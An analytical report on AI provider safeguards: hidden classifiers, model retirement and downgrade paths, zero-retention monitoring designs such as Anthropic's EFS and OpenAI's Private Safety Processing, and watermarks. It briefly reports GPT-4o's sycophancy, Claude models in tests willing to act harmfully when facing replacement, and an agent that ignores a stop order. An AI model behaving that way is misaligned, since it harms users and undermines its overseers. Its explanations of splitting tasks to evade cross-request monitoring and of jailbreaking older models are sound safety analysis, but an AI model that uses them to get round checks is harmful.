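Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This estimate is separate from the 5% of sessions with a visible fallback.

Anthropic worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers' work on powerful AI without comparable safeguards. One argument for hiding a safeguard against this is that a visible block lets determined users see which requests to reword. But because the safeguard was hidden, honest researchers couldn't tell whether a poor answer came from it, the model's limits or their own mistake. They could also draw wrong conclusions from an experiment and wouldn't know to report a false positive. Anthropic relies on such reports to improve its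 other classifiers.

After an outcry from researchers and developers, an Anthropic spokesperson apologised, telling Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 dates the revised description to 11 June, two days after launch. Flagged requests now go to an Opus model, and users can see when this happens.

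The reversal settled the complaint about secrecy but not whether Anthropic should restrict this work at all. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the whole category of refusals. Outsiders have more reason to question this restriction than one on weapons research, because restricting rivals' work also protects Anthropic's business.

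### Access for verified users

Better classifiers can't fully solve the problem in dual-use work, because a vaccine researcher and a weapons developer may ask the same question. Anthropic therefore relaxes some safeguards for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked.

The Cyber Verification Program lets approved security organisations use Opus 5 with fewer restrictions. As of September, Anthropic planned to add Mythos 5.1 soon. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to Claude's most capable models for research. It had enrolled its first participants by September and, according to paddo, was then open only to US organisations.

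Approval doesn't always solve the user's problem. paddo quotes one commenter who was in the cyber programme and still found Fable unusable for writing rules to detect attacks. Another said the programme lifts safeguards for a whole organisation rather than for individual users. If so, an approved organisation has to control its accounts carefully, because an intruder or a dishonest employee could use the same exemption.

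Anthropic also gives some customers indirect access to the stronger model, Mythos 5.1. Claude Security, a product for Enterprise plan customers, uses the model to scan their code for flaws and suggest repairs for a person to review. Customers see the findings but can't send the model their own requests.

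## Older model versions kept in service

Anthropic can send risky requests to Opus 4.8 only because it keeps that older model running. Customers can also choose an older model themselves. Most providers run several generations of models at once, and an older one may have weaker safeguards than its successors or faults that they don't have. How long it stays available depends on the provider's retirement policy.

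### From release to shutdown

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so nobody can use it after the provider turns it off. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* divides a model's life into four stages:

- *Active*: Anthropic fully supports the model and recommends it.
- *Legacy*: the model still works but gets no more updates.
- *Deprecated*: the model still works, but Anthropic has named a replacement and assigned a retirement date.
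- *Retired*: requests to the model fail.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* defined "legacy" in the same way in August 2026, but OpenAI has since reduced its list of model statuses to active, deprecated and shutdown. Deprecation is only an announcement, and a deprecated model continues to answer the same requests until its shutdown date.

A company can retire a model from its app and its API at different times, in either order. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 Preview from its API in July 2025 but kept it in ChatGPT's menu, VentureBeat reported. It removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October 2026 but kept it in the API. Cloud companies that resell a model may set their own retirement dates. Anthropic's dates don't apply to Amazon Bedrock, for example, and according to an answer to a customer on Microsoft Learn (2026), GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT did not affect its retirement from Microsoft's cloud.

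When a company removes a model from its app, most people lose access to it, but anyone with a developer account can still send it requests. Others may use it without knowing. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warns website owners that a chatbot or plugin they set up in 2024 may still run on GPT-4o mini. Protections built into ChatGPT, such as its age prediction, don't carry over to another company's product that uses the same model.

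### GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* describes how the company trained GPT-4o updates on users' choices between slightly different answers. This can reward *sycophancy*, flattering or agreeing with a user regardless of the truth, because people often like being agreed with. In April 2025, one update made the model so sycophantic that users baited it with absurd questions. OpenAI withdrew the update, but the earlier version it restored was still sycophantic.

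When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying subscribers after a backlash. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them needed time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. These users wanted the older model for its personality, not to get round a refusal, but that personality also made it risky for vulnerable people. The person choosing the riskier model could therefore also be the person it harmed.

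The evidence of that harm varies in quality. In February 2026, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI involving ChatGPT users who killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. Lawyers for the victims allege that GPT-4o put engagement ahead of safety. Consolidation is procedural and doesn't decide whether the claims are true. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* describes the model's role in the harm as fact, but an AI system wrote that summary from news coverage, and the OECD does not endorse it.

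The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. These cases can't show that GPT-4o was more dangerous than other models, because it was ChatGPT's main model for over a year and the group doesn't sample users at random. Some users credit the model with saving their lives, including a man who told the Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of suicide. Firmer evidence of a problem comes from OpenAI itself, which withdrew the April update and whose chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in October 2025 that the model was harming some users.

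OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. It said it had improved the personality of newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. But only paying subscribers could choose it, so the share among them was higher. The Decoder points out that 0.1% could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they struggled to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer alternatives.

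The February removal left several routes open:

- Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.
- Developers could use *chatgpt-4o-latest*, the API's copy of the ChatGPT version, until 17 February.
- Developers could also use fixed versions, called *snapshots*, from May, August and November 2024.

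These snapshots were older than the April 2025 update, so they lacked its extreme sycophancy. But other companies could still use them to build companion apps after OpenAI had stopped offering GPT-4o to its own users. Most uses of an API are less personal. A program that sorts invoices, for example, doesn't put anyone at risk of bonding emotionally with the model.

OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would remove the last two snapshots from the API on 14 January 2027. This gave users three months' notice, although OpenAI's policy is to give six for this kind of model. The policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but Digital Matters found no reason given in the announcement. One user complained in a thread title on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

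### How long a known weakness can last

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get only two weeks. These periods give customers time to test a replacement, but they also determine how long a weak model stays available after OpenAI decides to retire it.

| Model | Left ChatGPT | API notice | API shutdown | Extra time in the API |
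|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 13 February 2026 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 8 months |
| GPT-5 | 13 February 2026 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 10 months |
| GPT-4o | 13 February 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 11 months |

The notice period accounts for only part of the delay. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT eight months before it gave notice for the API.

Two of the models that NBC News tested in 2025 remained available long after the results came out. o4-mini, which nearly always complied with the reporters' jailbreak, stayed in ChatGPT for about four more months and in the API for about a year. According to endoflife.date, a site that tracks software retirements, it was retired on schedule. GPT-5-mini is due to leave the API on 11 December 2026, 14 months after the report. OpenAI may have fixed the jailbreak on either model in the meantime, so these dates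 don't show how long the models were vulnerable.

OpenAI says that some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity. They have to go through the sales team, so OpenAI knows who they are. This makes the route much less useful to an anonymous attacker than the open API.

### Other providers' policies

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, a third of OpenAI's standard period. When it retired Opus 4.1 in August 2026, developers had 61 days to move. It also gives most active models a tentative earliest retirement date, usually a year after release. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5 as available until at least June 2027, Fable 5.1 until September and Fable 5.2 until November. If it keeps to these dates, customers will be able to choose among all three for months, and an improvement made only in the newest version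 won't protect the other two.

In October 2025, Anthropic closed deprecated models to new customers and let existing ones continue until retirement. It now defines a deprecated model only as one that still works but isn't recommended, without that restriction. Google Cloud still blocks new access one month before a model's retirement date, and requests to a retired model usually return an error.

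In its Gemini API for developers, Google sometimes redirects requests to a newer model. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026. Eight weeks later, it deprecated the model and began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）*, a Japanese list of retirement dates, Google planned to do the same with Gemini 2.5 Flash from 1 December and charge customers the new model's price.

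Redirecting requests from an old model to a newer one is the reverse of an automatic fallback. It quickly closes the route to the old model and keeps customers' software running. But a customer who tested a product on one model suddenly gets answers from another, and a program that relied on the old model's behaviour may go wrong without producing an error. Shutting down the old model and returning an error is more disruptive, but the customer then knows that something has changed.

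### Whether older models are less safe

A model's age is a poor guide to its safety. In mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models with some of the external safeguards relaxed. Anthropic's *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025) reported that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 to help simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini within three days of each other in April 2025, so age can't explain why o3 differed from the other two.

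Reasoning doesn't fully explain it either, since o3 and o4-mini are both reasoning models. o4-mini is the smaller of the two, which fits the pattern in ChatGPT's fallback models. The result also depends on the test. In OpenAI's half of the exercise, o3 and o4-mini both resisted jailbreaks better than Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did, so a provider's decision to retire or keep o4-mini might depend on which company's results it used.

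A replacement model can also reduce one safety problem without reducing another. According to the GPT-5 system card, GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052 on a test of sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). The two models did about equally well against known jailbreaks. Moving users from GPT-4o to the fast version of GPT-5 therefore reduced the sycophancy that had led to the complaints, but did little to stop people seeking dangerous instructions.

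Some newer models refuse less than the ones they replace. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 120 questions about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drug use to GPT-5 and GPT-4o through the API for *The Illusion of AI Safety* (2025). It judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful, against 52 of GPT-4o's. With so few questions, the gap could be due to chance. OpenAI objected that the tests did not reflect improvements it had since made in ChatGPT. Still, the results do not suggest that GPT-5 was safer on these subjects when used through the API.

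A newer model may refuse less because its developer intends it to. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it also said it was working to reduce unnecessary refusals and on a version of ChatGPT for adults. If a model stops refusing harmless questions, its refusal rate falls without loss of safety. A comparison between versions therefore has to count harmful answers and unnecessary refusals separately.

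In Anthropic's 2026 tests, many attacks with hidden instructions succeeded against Opus 4.8, so an older model can be a bad choice for an agent that reads untrusted files. But older models are also less able to do damage. The tests also found that Opus 5 was much worse than the newer Mythos 5.1 at exploiting Firefox flaws.

An older model's lower capability reduces the danger in hacking or weapons, where the harm depends on skill, but not the danger of sycophancy. GPT-4o could encourage someone's delusion without matching its successors at biology or programming, and its users valued it partly for qualities that the newer models lacked.

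### Whether models become easier to break

A model's trained refusals stay the same once its developer stops updating it, while attackers keep finding new techniques. Suppose people publish *k* new jailbreaks after the last update, and each has an independent chance *p* of working on the old model. The chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each new jailbreak independently has a 3% chance of working on an old model, the chance that at least one works is 26% after ten jailbreaks and 78% after fifty. The true figures would probably rise more slowly, because many jailbreaks are similar and tend to fail on the same models. But the chance can only go up while the defences stay the same. Attackers can also use newer AI models to search for jailbreaks, so finding one may become easier even if the old model doesn't change.

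The provider of a hosted model can put a new safety classifier in front of an old version without changing how the model answers ordinary requests. But classifiers cost money to run and test, and a provider has little reason to spend much on a model with few users and a retirement date. The concern about outdated defences is therefore strongest for models that the provider has stopped monitoring, and outsiders can't tell from "legacy" status alone whether that has happened.

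Jailbreaking a model also tends to become less useful as the model ages. GPT-4o was one of the most capable models available in May 2024, but by late 2026 many newer models, including some that anyone can download, give better help than a jailbroken GPT-4o. An old model may also become easier to jailbreak over the same period, and which change matters more will depend on the subject.

### Reasons to keep old models

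Businesses want products that behave the same way from one month to the next. OpenAI's replacement for GPT-4o in the API is GPT-6 Luna, which costs less per token (the unit of text providers charge for). But Digital Matters warns that Luna reasons before it answers by default, so it can be slower, cost more in total and break older plugins. Replacing a model can also create new safety problems. A company that has carefully tested a health or legal product on one model has to repeat the tests on the next, and is more likely to do them badly if the deadline is short.

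Researchers need old models to repeat earlier experiments and to measure whether newer ones are safer. Anthropic says it retires models because it needs the capacity, and it lists researchers' loss of access among the downsides. Testers could compare GPT-4o and GPT-5 only because they could use both. Giving vetted researchers access would keep most of this benefit without leaving old models open to everyone.

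Users' attachment to a model is harder to accommodate. A researcher at Syracuse University found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions about its retirement. Some of these people may be at risk both from the model and from losing it suddenly. Anthropic advises users to keep in mind that it has deprecated most of its models about a year after release, which may help people who learn this before they become attached.

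Retirement may also affect how models behave. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that some Claude models, in tests, were motivated to take harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic has promised to keep its models' parameters and hopes to make past models available to the public again one day. It has already kept one retired model available. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that paying users can still talk to Claude Opus 3, which officially retired in January 2026.

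Anthropic controls the parameters of its retired models, so it could release them with up-to-date classifiers or only to certain users. Whether a revived model opens a downgrade path would depend on those precautions. Opus 3 dates from early 2024 and is far behind current models in biology and hacking, so its return adds little risk in those areas.

### Exemptions for existing customers and models

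Providers that phase out a feature often let current users keep using it. OpenAI is doing this with *fine-tuning*, in which customers train a model further on their own examples. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, even when the customer doesn't intend this, because it changes the parameters that produce them.

| Date | Who can no longer start fine-tuning at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never done it |
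| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 15 December 2026 | Everyone else |

OpenAI originally set the last date as 6 January 2027, but Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) reports that the company moved the date earlier. Customers can keep using models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI shuts down the underlying model, which is scheduled for 14 January 2027 for versions of GPT-4o.

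Limiting a feature to customers who already use it protects businesses that have invested in it and stops the number of users from growing. As a safeguard it is crude, because it sorts customers by past activity rather than trustworthiness. An attacker with an active old account keeps access that a careful newcomer can't get, and such accounts become more valuable to steal. The same is true of Google's September 2026 decision to limit its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, which it made to preserve capacity.

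Another company may also keep fine-tuning available. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) told current customers of Microsoft's Foundry platform that they could continue to fine-tune both models there.

Lawmakers make similar exemptions for products already on the market. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to document each model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them for safety and report serious incidents, among other duties. Under Article 111, a provider that put a model on the EU market before that date has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

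GPT-5 came out five days after the cut-off, so it had no grace period. GPT-4o and o4-mini came out before the cut-off, so the duties don't apply to them until August 2027. OpenAI has already removed o4-mini from the API and is due to remove GPT-4o more than six months before that deadline, so it can retire both from general use before the duties apply. A temporary exemption can therefore work much like a permanent one for hosted models that last about two years. Of the models released before the cut-off, only those still on the market after August 2027 will have to comply.

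Even those models may keep part of the exemption. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that providers don't have to retrain older models, or make them unlearn material, if this is impossible for past work or would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify such gaps. The guidelines also treat a provider's further development of a model as part of that model's lifecycle, so a version released after August 2025 could in some cases share an older model's deadline.

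## Business traffic that developers do not store

Businesses that stay on an older Claude model can also keep its older privacy terms. Some have a *zero data retention* agreement, under which the provider can check each request as it arrives but keeps no record that it could search for misuse spread over many requests. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both worked on ways to find such misuse without storing these customers' data themselves.

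### Checks on one request and on many

A *real-time check* examines a request or an answer while the model is handling it, and can block it immediately. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 work this way. *Cross-request monitoring* compares requests from different conversations, days or accounts. It can reveal a plan that isn't apparent from any single request, but it needs some record of the earlier requests and may detect the plan only after the model has answered several of them.

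Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. In one conversation, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software. In a later conversation, they ask about remote access or what security tools can detect. A network administrator might ask either question, but together they could be preparation for a cyberattack.

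Suppose, with invented figures, that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that attackers are five times as likely as other customers to ask each of six questions. If an account asks one of them, the chance that it belongs to an attacker rises from 0.01% to 0.05%. Blocking everyone who asked that question would block about 2,000 honest customers for each attacker. If an account asks all six, and the questions are independent, the chance is 5⁶ ÷ (5⁶ + 9,999), or about 61%.

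If a system discards each question after checking it, its estimate never exceeds 0.05%. The 61% estimate is too high for real traffic, because a security engineer may have good reason to ask all six questions. Someone would still have to investigate before accusing the customer.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives other examples. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker keeps making small changes to a prompt until the model answers. Government spying and data extortion may also show up only when software can compare many requests.

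The record doesn't always have to contain the full text. A provider could count how many requests it has blocked from each account, which might expose someone who keeps rewording the same request. A count wouldn't reveal a task split into harmless-looking parts, because the real-time check blocks none of them. But cross-request monitoring always needs some record, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026).

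### Why developers had no record

Zero data retention is a contract between the developer and a business. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company offers it to eligible API customers and its staff can't review their content. The one exception is images that OpenAI's systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps and has people review because US law requires it to report apparent abuse material. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero data retention never applied to consumer ChatGPT plans.

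Cloud platforms also left developers without a record of business traffic. Amazon Bedrock sells access to models from several developers, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advertises that it never shares customers' data with them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reports that this was true of every Claude model on Bedrock before Fable 5. Anthropic therefore couldn't look for patterns in that traffic, whatever its own storage policy.

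From May 2026, Amazon's customers could also use Claude Platform on AWS. Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Platform on AWS with managed AI agent tools* explains that Anthropic runs this service itself and processes the data outside Amazon's boundary. Whether Anthropic had a record of a customer's traffic could therefore depend on which service the customer bought through Amazon, even for the same model.

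Hospitals, banks and law firms have legal and practical reasons not to let AI developers store their traffic. An American hospital needs a specific contract with any company that handles patient data for it, and it may have one with Amazon but not with Anthropic. Law firms must keep their clients' material confidential, and banks hold information that could move markets. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that adding another supplier that stores data can require a business to notify all its customers and update their contracts.

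Hackers can also steal stored conversations, and courts can demand them. DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that a court in the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never stored their data.

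### Anthropic's 30-day rule

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it required prompts and answers to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered the models. Anthropic's original notice, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, described this as a trust and safety measure. People on Claude's consumer plans saw no change, since Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule affected businesses that had zero data retention, either directly with Anthropic or through a cloud company.

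Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets out the current policy. A *Covered Model* is one that Anthropic considers a substantial step up from earlier models and riskier if misused. The rules apply even when a customer buys the model from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The list now contains versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos.

Automated systems examine the stored conversations by default. If they flag something, a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. According to DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years.

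Models not on the list kept their existing terms. A business could use Fable 5 in one workspace with retention switched on and keep zero data retention for older models in its other workspaces. Businesses could no longer use Anthropic's most capable models with less monitoring, but they could still use weaker ones that way. A model that can do less harm needs less protection, and Claude's switch to a less capable model is based on the same reasoning.

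Opus 5.5 fits this reasoning less well. Anthropic considered it capable enough in biology to need classifiers like Fable 5's, but it is not a Covered Model, so eligible customers can use it without Anthropic keeping a record. The classifiers still check each request, but a biology project spread across many conversations would be harder to recognise.

#### Customers' objections

The rule upset Amazon's customers in particular. At launch, they could use Fable 5 on Bedrock only with a setting that sent their prompts and answers to Anthropic to be stored for 30 days. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at the firm Securosis, wrote in a critique for InfoQ's readers that Bedrock's whole value was its neutral position between companies and model developers. He also worried that US authorities could demand European customers' data from Anthropic, because it is an American company.

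Farris also criticised Amazon for releasing the data-sharing setting at the same time as the models, without warning customers' security teams. Changes to the setting appeared in a different log from other Bedrock activity, so a company's existing alerts could miss an employee switching it on. Amazon later advised customers to keep Fable 5 in separate projects. Anthropic now says that retained data from Bedrock and Google's cloud stays with Amazon and Google.

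Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the new models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because it didn't want to expose its private questions.

In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that customers would dislike the retention rule and that it could hurt the company's business, especially if competitors didn't follow. Anthropic still called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

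### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI announced on 19 August 2026 that it would continue to offer zero data retention for its most capable models. It also previewed *Private Safety Processing*, which looks for patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI describes it like this:

1. The customer's prompts and answers stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them on its own computers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
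2. Automated systems examine related requests together.
3. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the type of activity and its severity, while the customer receives the full alert.
4. OpenAI decides whether to act, for example against the account. Its staff can't read the conversations, even after an alert.
5. The customer investigates using its own records. It can share relevant conversations with OpenAI if it wants to appeal or help with an investigation.

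OpenAI can therefore act against a dishonest customer, but it has little evidence for judging whether an alert is right. A company that tests its own software for flaws could trigger the same kind of alert as a hacker. The company would then have to choose between showing OpenAI sensitive material and accepting a restriction that may be a mistake.

Gogia told CBINEWS that Anthropic and OpenAI differed over who should hold the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, whereas OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. He thought OpenAI's design was feasible, since security companies have long worked with signals derived from data they don't keep, but that verifying it would be the difficult part.

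#### How software could read data that staff cannot

Software has to decrypt and read text to find a pattern in it. DeepLearning.AI pointed out in early September that neither company had explained how its software would read data that the company says it can't see. A promise about employees' access also doesn't cover access by the company's systems.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy infrastructure, proposes technical guarantees for safety checks. One is *confidential computing*, in which hardware protects data from the computer's operator while a program is using it. Combined with remote attestation, which shows what software a computer is running, this could let a customer release its encryption key only to an approved monitoring program. The program would read the conversations inside the protected hardware and send out only alerts.

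Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. The developer will want to update the monitoring program when attackers find a new method. If it can do so without the customer's approval, the customer no longer knows what the program sends out, but if every customer has to approve each change, some will run outdated monitoring for weeks.

In August 2026, OpenAI was testing the system with early customers. It planned to start the roll-out and publish a technical white paper in September, but it is unclear whether it did either.

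### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, Anthropic announced *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* (EFS) with Fable 5.1. EFS is its own system for customers that can't let it store their data. More than 100 customers helped to develop it, including eight members of a risk centre for large US banks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes the centre's president as saying they had worked out who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and when a person may look.

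With EFS, prompts and answers can be stored in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen or leaked an employee's login details. Alerts go to the customer, whose staff review them.

Anthropic offers customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review as separate options, so a business can choose only what it needs. EFS itself is free, but the cloud company charges for storing and moving the data.

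Calling this zero data retention is only partly accurate, because the 30 days of conversations still exist even though Anthropic keeps none of them. Popular AI (2026) argued in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that where a compulsory copy is kept is a separate question from whether it exists. A bank that already has secure storage may care mainly about where the copy is kept, but its existence also matters to a company worried about theft or a court order. DeepLearning.AI notes that neither developer has said whether a lawsuit against it could reach logs on a customer's servers.

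#### The temporary exemption

EFS wasn't ready in September, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ordinary zero data retention in the meantime. It has since extended this arrangement to Fable 5.2. For these customers, Anthropic gave up the cross-request monitoring that it had called essential a few weeks earlier.

Anthropic limits the exemption to customers' internal business applications, which excludes a public chatbot that strangers could misuse. It knows which organisations have the exemption, because it either contacts them or considers their requests, and it can withdraw the exemption if someone misuses it. These limits make a malicious customer less likely, but they offer less protection against an outsider who has stolen an employee's login. Anthropic also lets some companies that build products on Claude offer the exemption to their own eligible customers,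 which gives an intruder more accounts to target.

Real-time classifiers and Anthropic's enforcement systems still apply to all this traffic. OpenAI also kept checking each request from customers with zero data retention. Someone who openly asked for help with a dangerous task therefore met the same classifiers as any other user of that model. But because these routes were monitored less, carefully dividing the task into parts gave a user a better chance of going unnoticed.

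#### The public beta

Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers in a public beta on 23 November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that when the system detects a possible threat, it creates a *Safety Case*, an alert that contains no prompts or answers. The customer can feed this alert into its existing security software. *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) adds that the customer's security team reviews the flagged conversations and reports back to Anthropic.

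The beta covers Anthropic's own platform and the Amazon and Google clouds, with Microsoft's still to come. On Bedrock and in Google's deployments, the cloud company runs the monitoring and keeps the data within its systems. Anthropic relies on the cloud company to operate its safeguard there, although the 30-day rule in June was meant to apply the same way everywhere.

| Arrangement | Where conversations are stored | What the developer can see | Who investigates alerts |
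|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the cloud company | Flagged conversations | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
| Temporary exemption | Nowhere | Each request as software checks it | No stored conversations to investigate |
| Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or encrypted at OpenAI | Type and severity of an alert | The customer, with OpenAI deciding on penalties |
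| EFS with all options on | In the customer's cloud account | What the customer reports back | The customer |

### Weak points in the new systems

A customer that reviews its own alerts has good reason to act on a stolen login or an agent that breaks into its databases, because it is the victim, but it has less reason to report its own misuse. If a company or its security team is behind the misuse, EFS could send the alert to the people responsible. Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement what happens if a customer ignores a serious alert. OpenAI's design handles this better because OpenAI also receives a signal and can act on it.

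Smaller customers may struggle to investigate misuse even when they are honest. Large banks already have staff who watch for misuse by employees, but a small medical company may have nobody who can tell an attack from unusual research. Gogia told CBINEWS that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it.

Separate storage could also hide attacks that involve several companies. If an attacker stole logins from three businesses and sent a third of a task through each, software that examines each customer's traffic separately would find only a fragment in each account. Both developers mention misuse coordinated across accounts, but neither explains in its announcement whether the software can compare different customers' data. An attacker can also divide the work between OpenAI and Anthropic, so that neither has the complete record.

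A 30-day window can also miss attacks that are spread over months. Someone who sends one part of a task every two weeks will never have more than three parts in the window at once. Keeping data longer would catch slower attacks, but it would also expose more of every honest customer's conversations to theft or a court order.

By early September, according to DeepLearning.AI, neither company had published its criteria for classifying activity as unsafe or an independent audit of its design. Customers therefore had to trust the developers on privacy, and everyone else had to trust them on how much misuse the systems would catch.

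### How strong the safety case is

Retaining business traffic can harm privacy even if the developer behaves well. If retention causes a hospital to break a confidentiality rule, the hospital has harmed its patients' interests even if nobody at Anthropic ever opens the file. Most of the conversations are harmless, so retention is certain to reduce privacy for many customers in order to catch a few attackers. Customers also can't easily tell what will lead a person to read their data, because the developer decides what counts as a potential harm.

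The safety case is that the damage from one missed attack could far outweigh this drawback, and could fall on people who never agreed to the customer's privacy terms. This case is stronger for the most capable models, particularly when they act as agents for hours with little supervision. Monitoring can also protect the customer from its own agent. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps working after being told to stop.

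If Anthropic requires a stored record, businesses may also move to a rival that doesn't, or run a model on their own machines, where no provider monitors them. Monitoring may catch less misuse when the customer stores the data than when Anthropic does, but customer storage could still improve safety overall if it keeps more traffic under some cross-request monitoring.

There is little public evidence that this monitoring catches what real-time checks miss. Anthropic says it has seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse, including the theft of business customers' logins, but it describes no individual case. Pogorelec cites Anthropic's September threat report on an operation against about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen logins between sessions. A record should help to expose this kind of activity, but Pogorelec doesn't say how Anthropic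 discovered the operation or whether real-time checks had missed it.

The four exploits that Trajectory Labs built with partial help from Fable 5.1 offer some indirect support, since they show that splitting up a task can work in practice. The tests didn't measure whether cross-request monitoring would have caught the exploits.

The lack of known cases in zero-retention traffic isn't reassuring, because developers had no records to search. Consumer accounts and the business traffic stored since June provide a better test. Anthropic could publish the number of misuse cases there that it detected only by comparing requests, without revealing any customer's data.

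## Watermarks and labels on AI-generated content

A *watermark* is a hidden signal in generated content that a detector can recognise later. A provider can monitor requests only while people are using its service. Once a picture or an essay has left the service, a watermark may be the only remaining sign of where it came from. Many generators don't add one, so a person who wants unmarked content can often get it by choosing a different generator.

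### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a way to hide a signal in these choices in 2023, and *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) sets out the mathematics:

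1. The text so far and a secret key determine a *green list*, a random-looking subset of the vocabulary that changes at each step.
2. The generator adds a small bonus to the score of every token on the green list.
3. It then chooses the next token as usual, so green tokens appear more often than they would by chance.

A detector that knows the key can rebuild the green list for each position in a text and count how many tokens are green. It then calculates:

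z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

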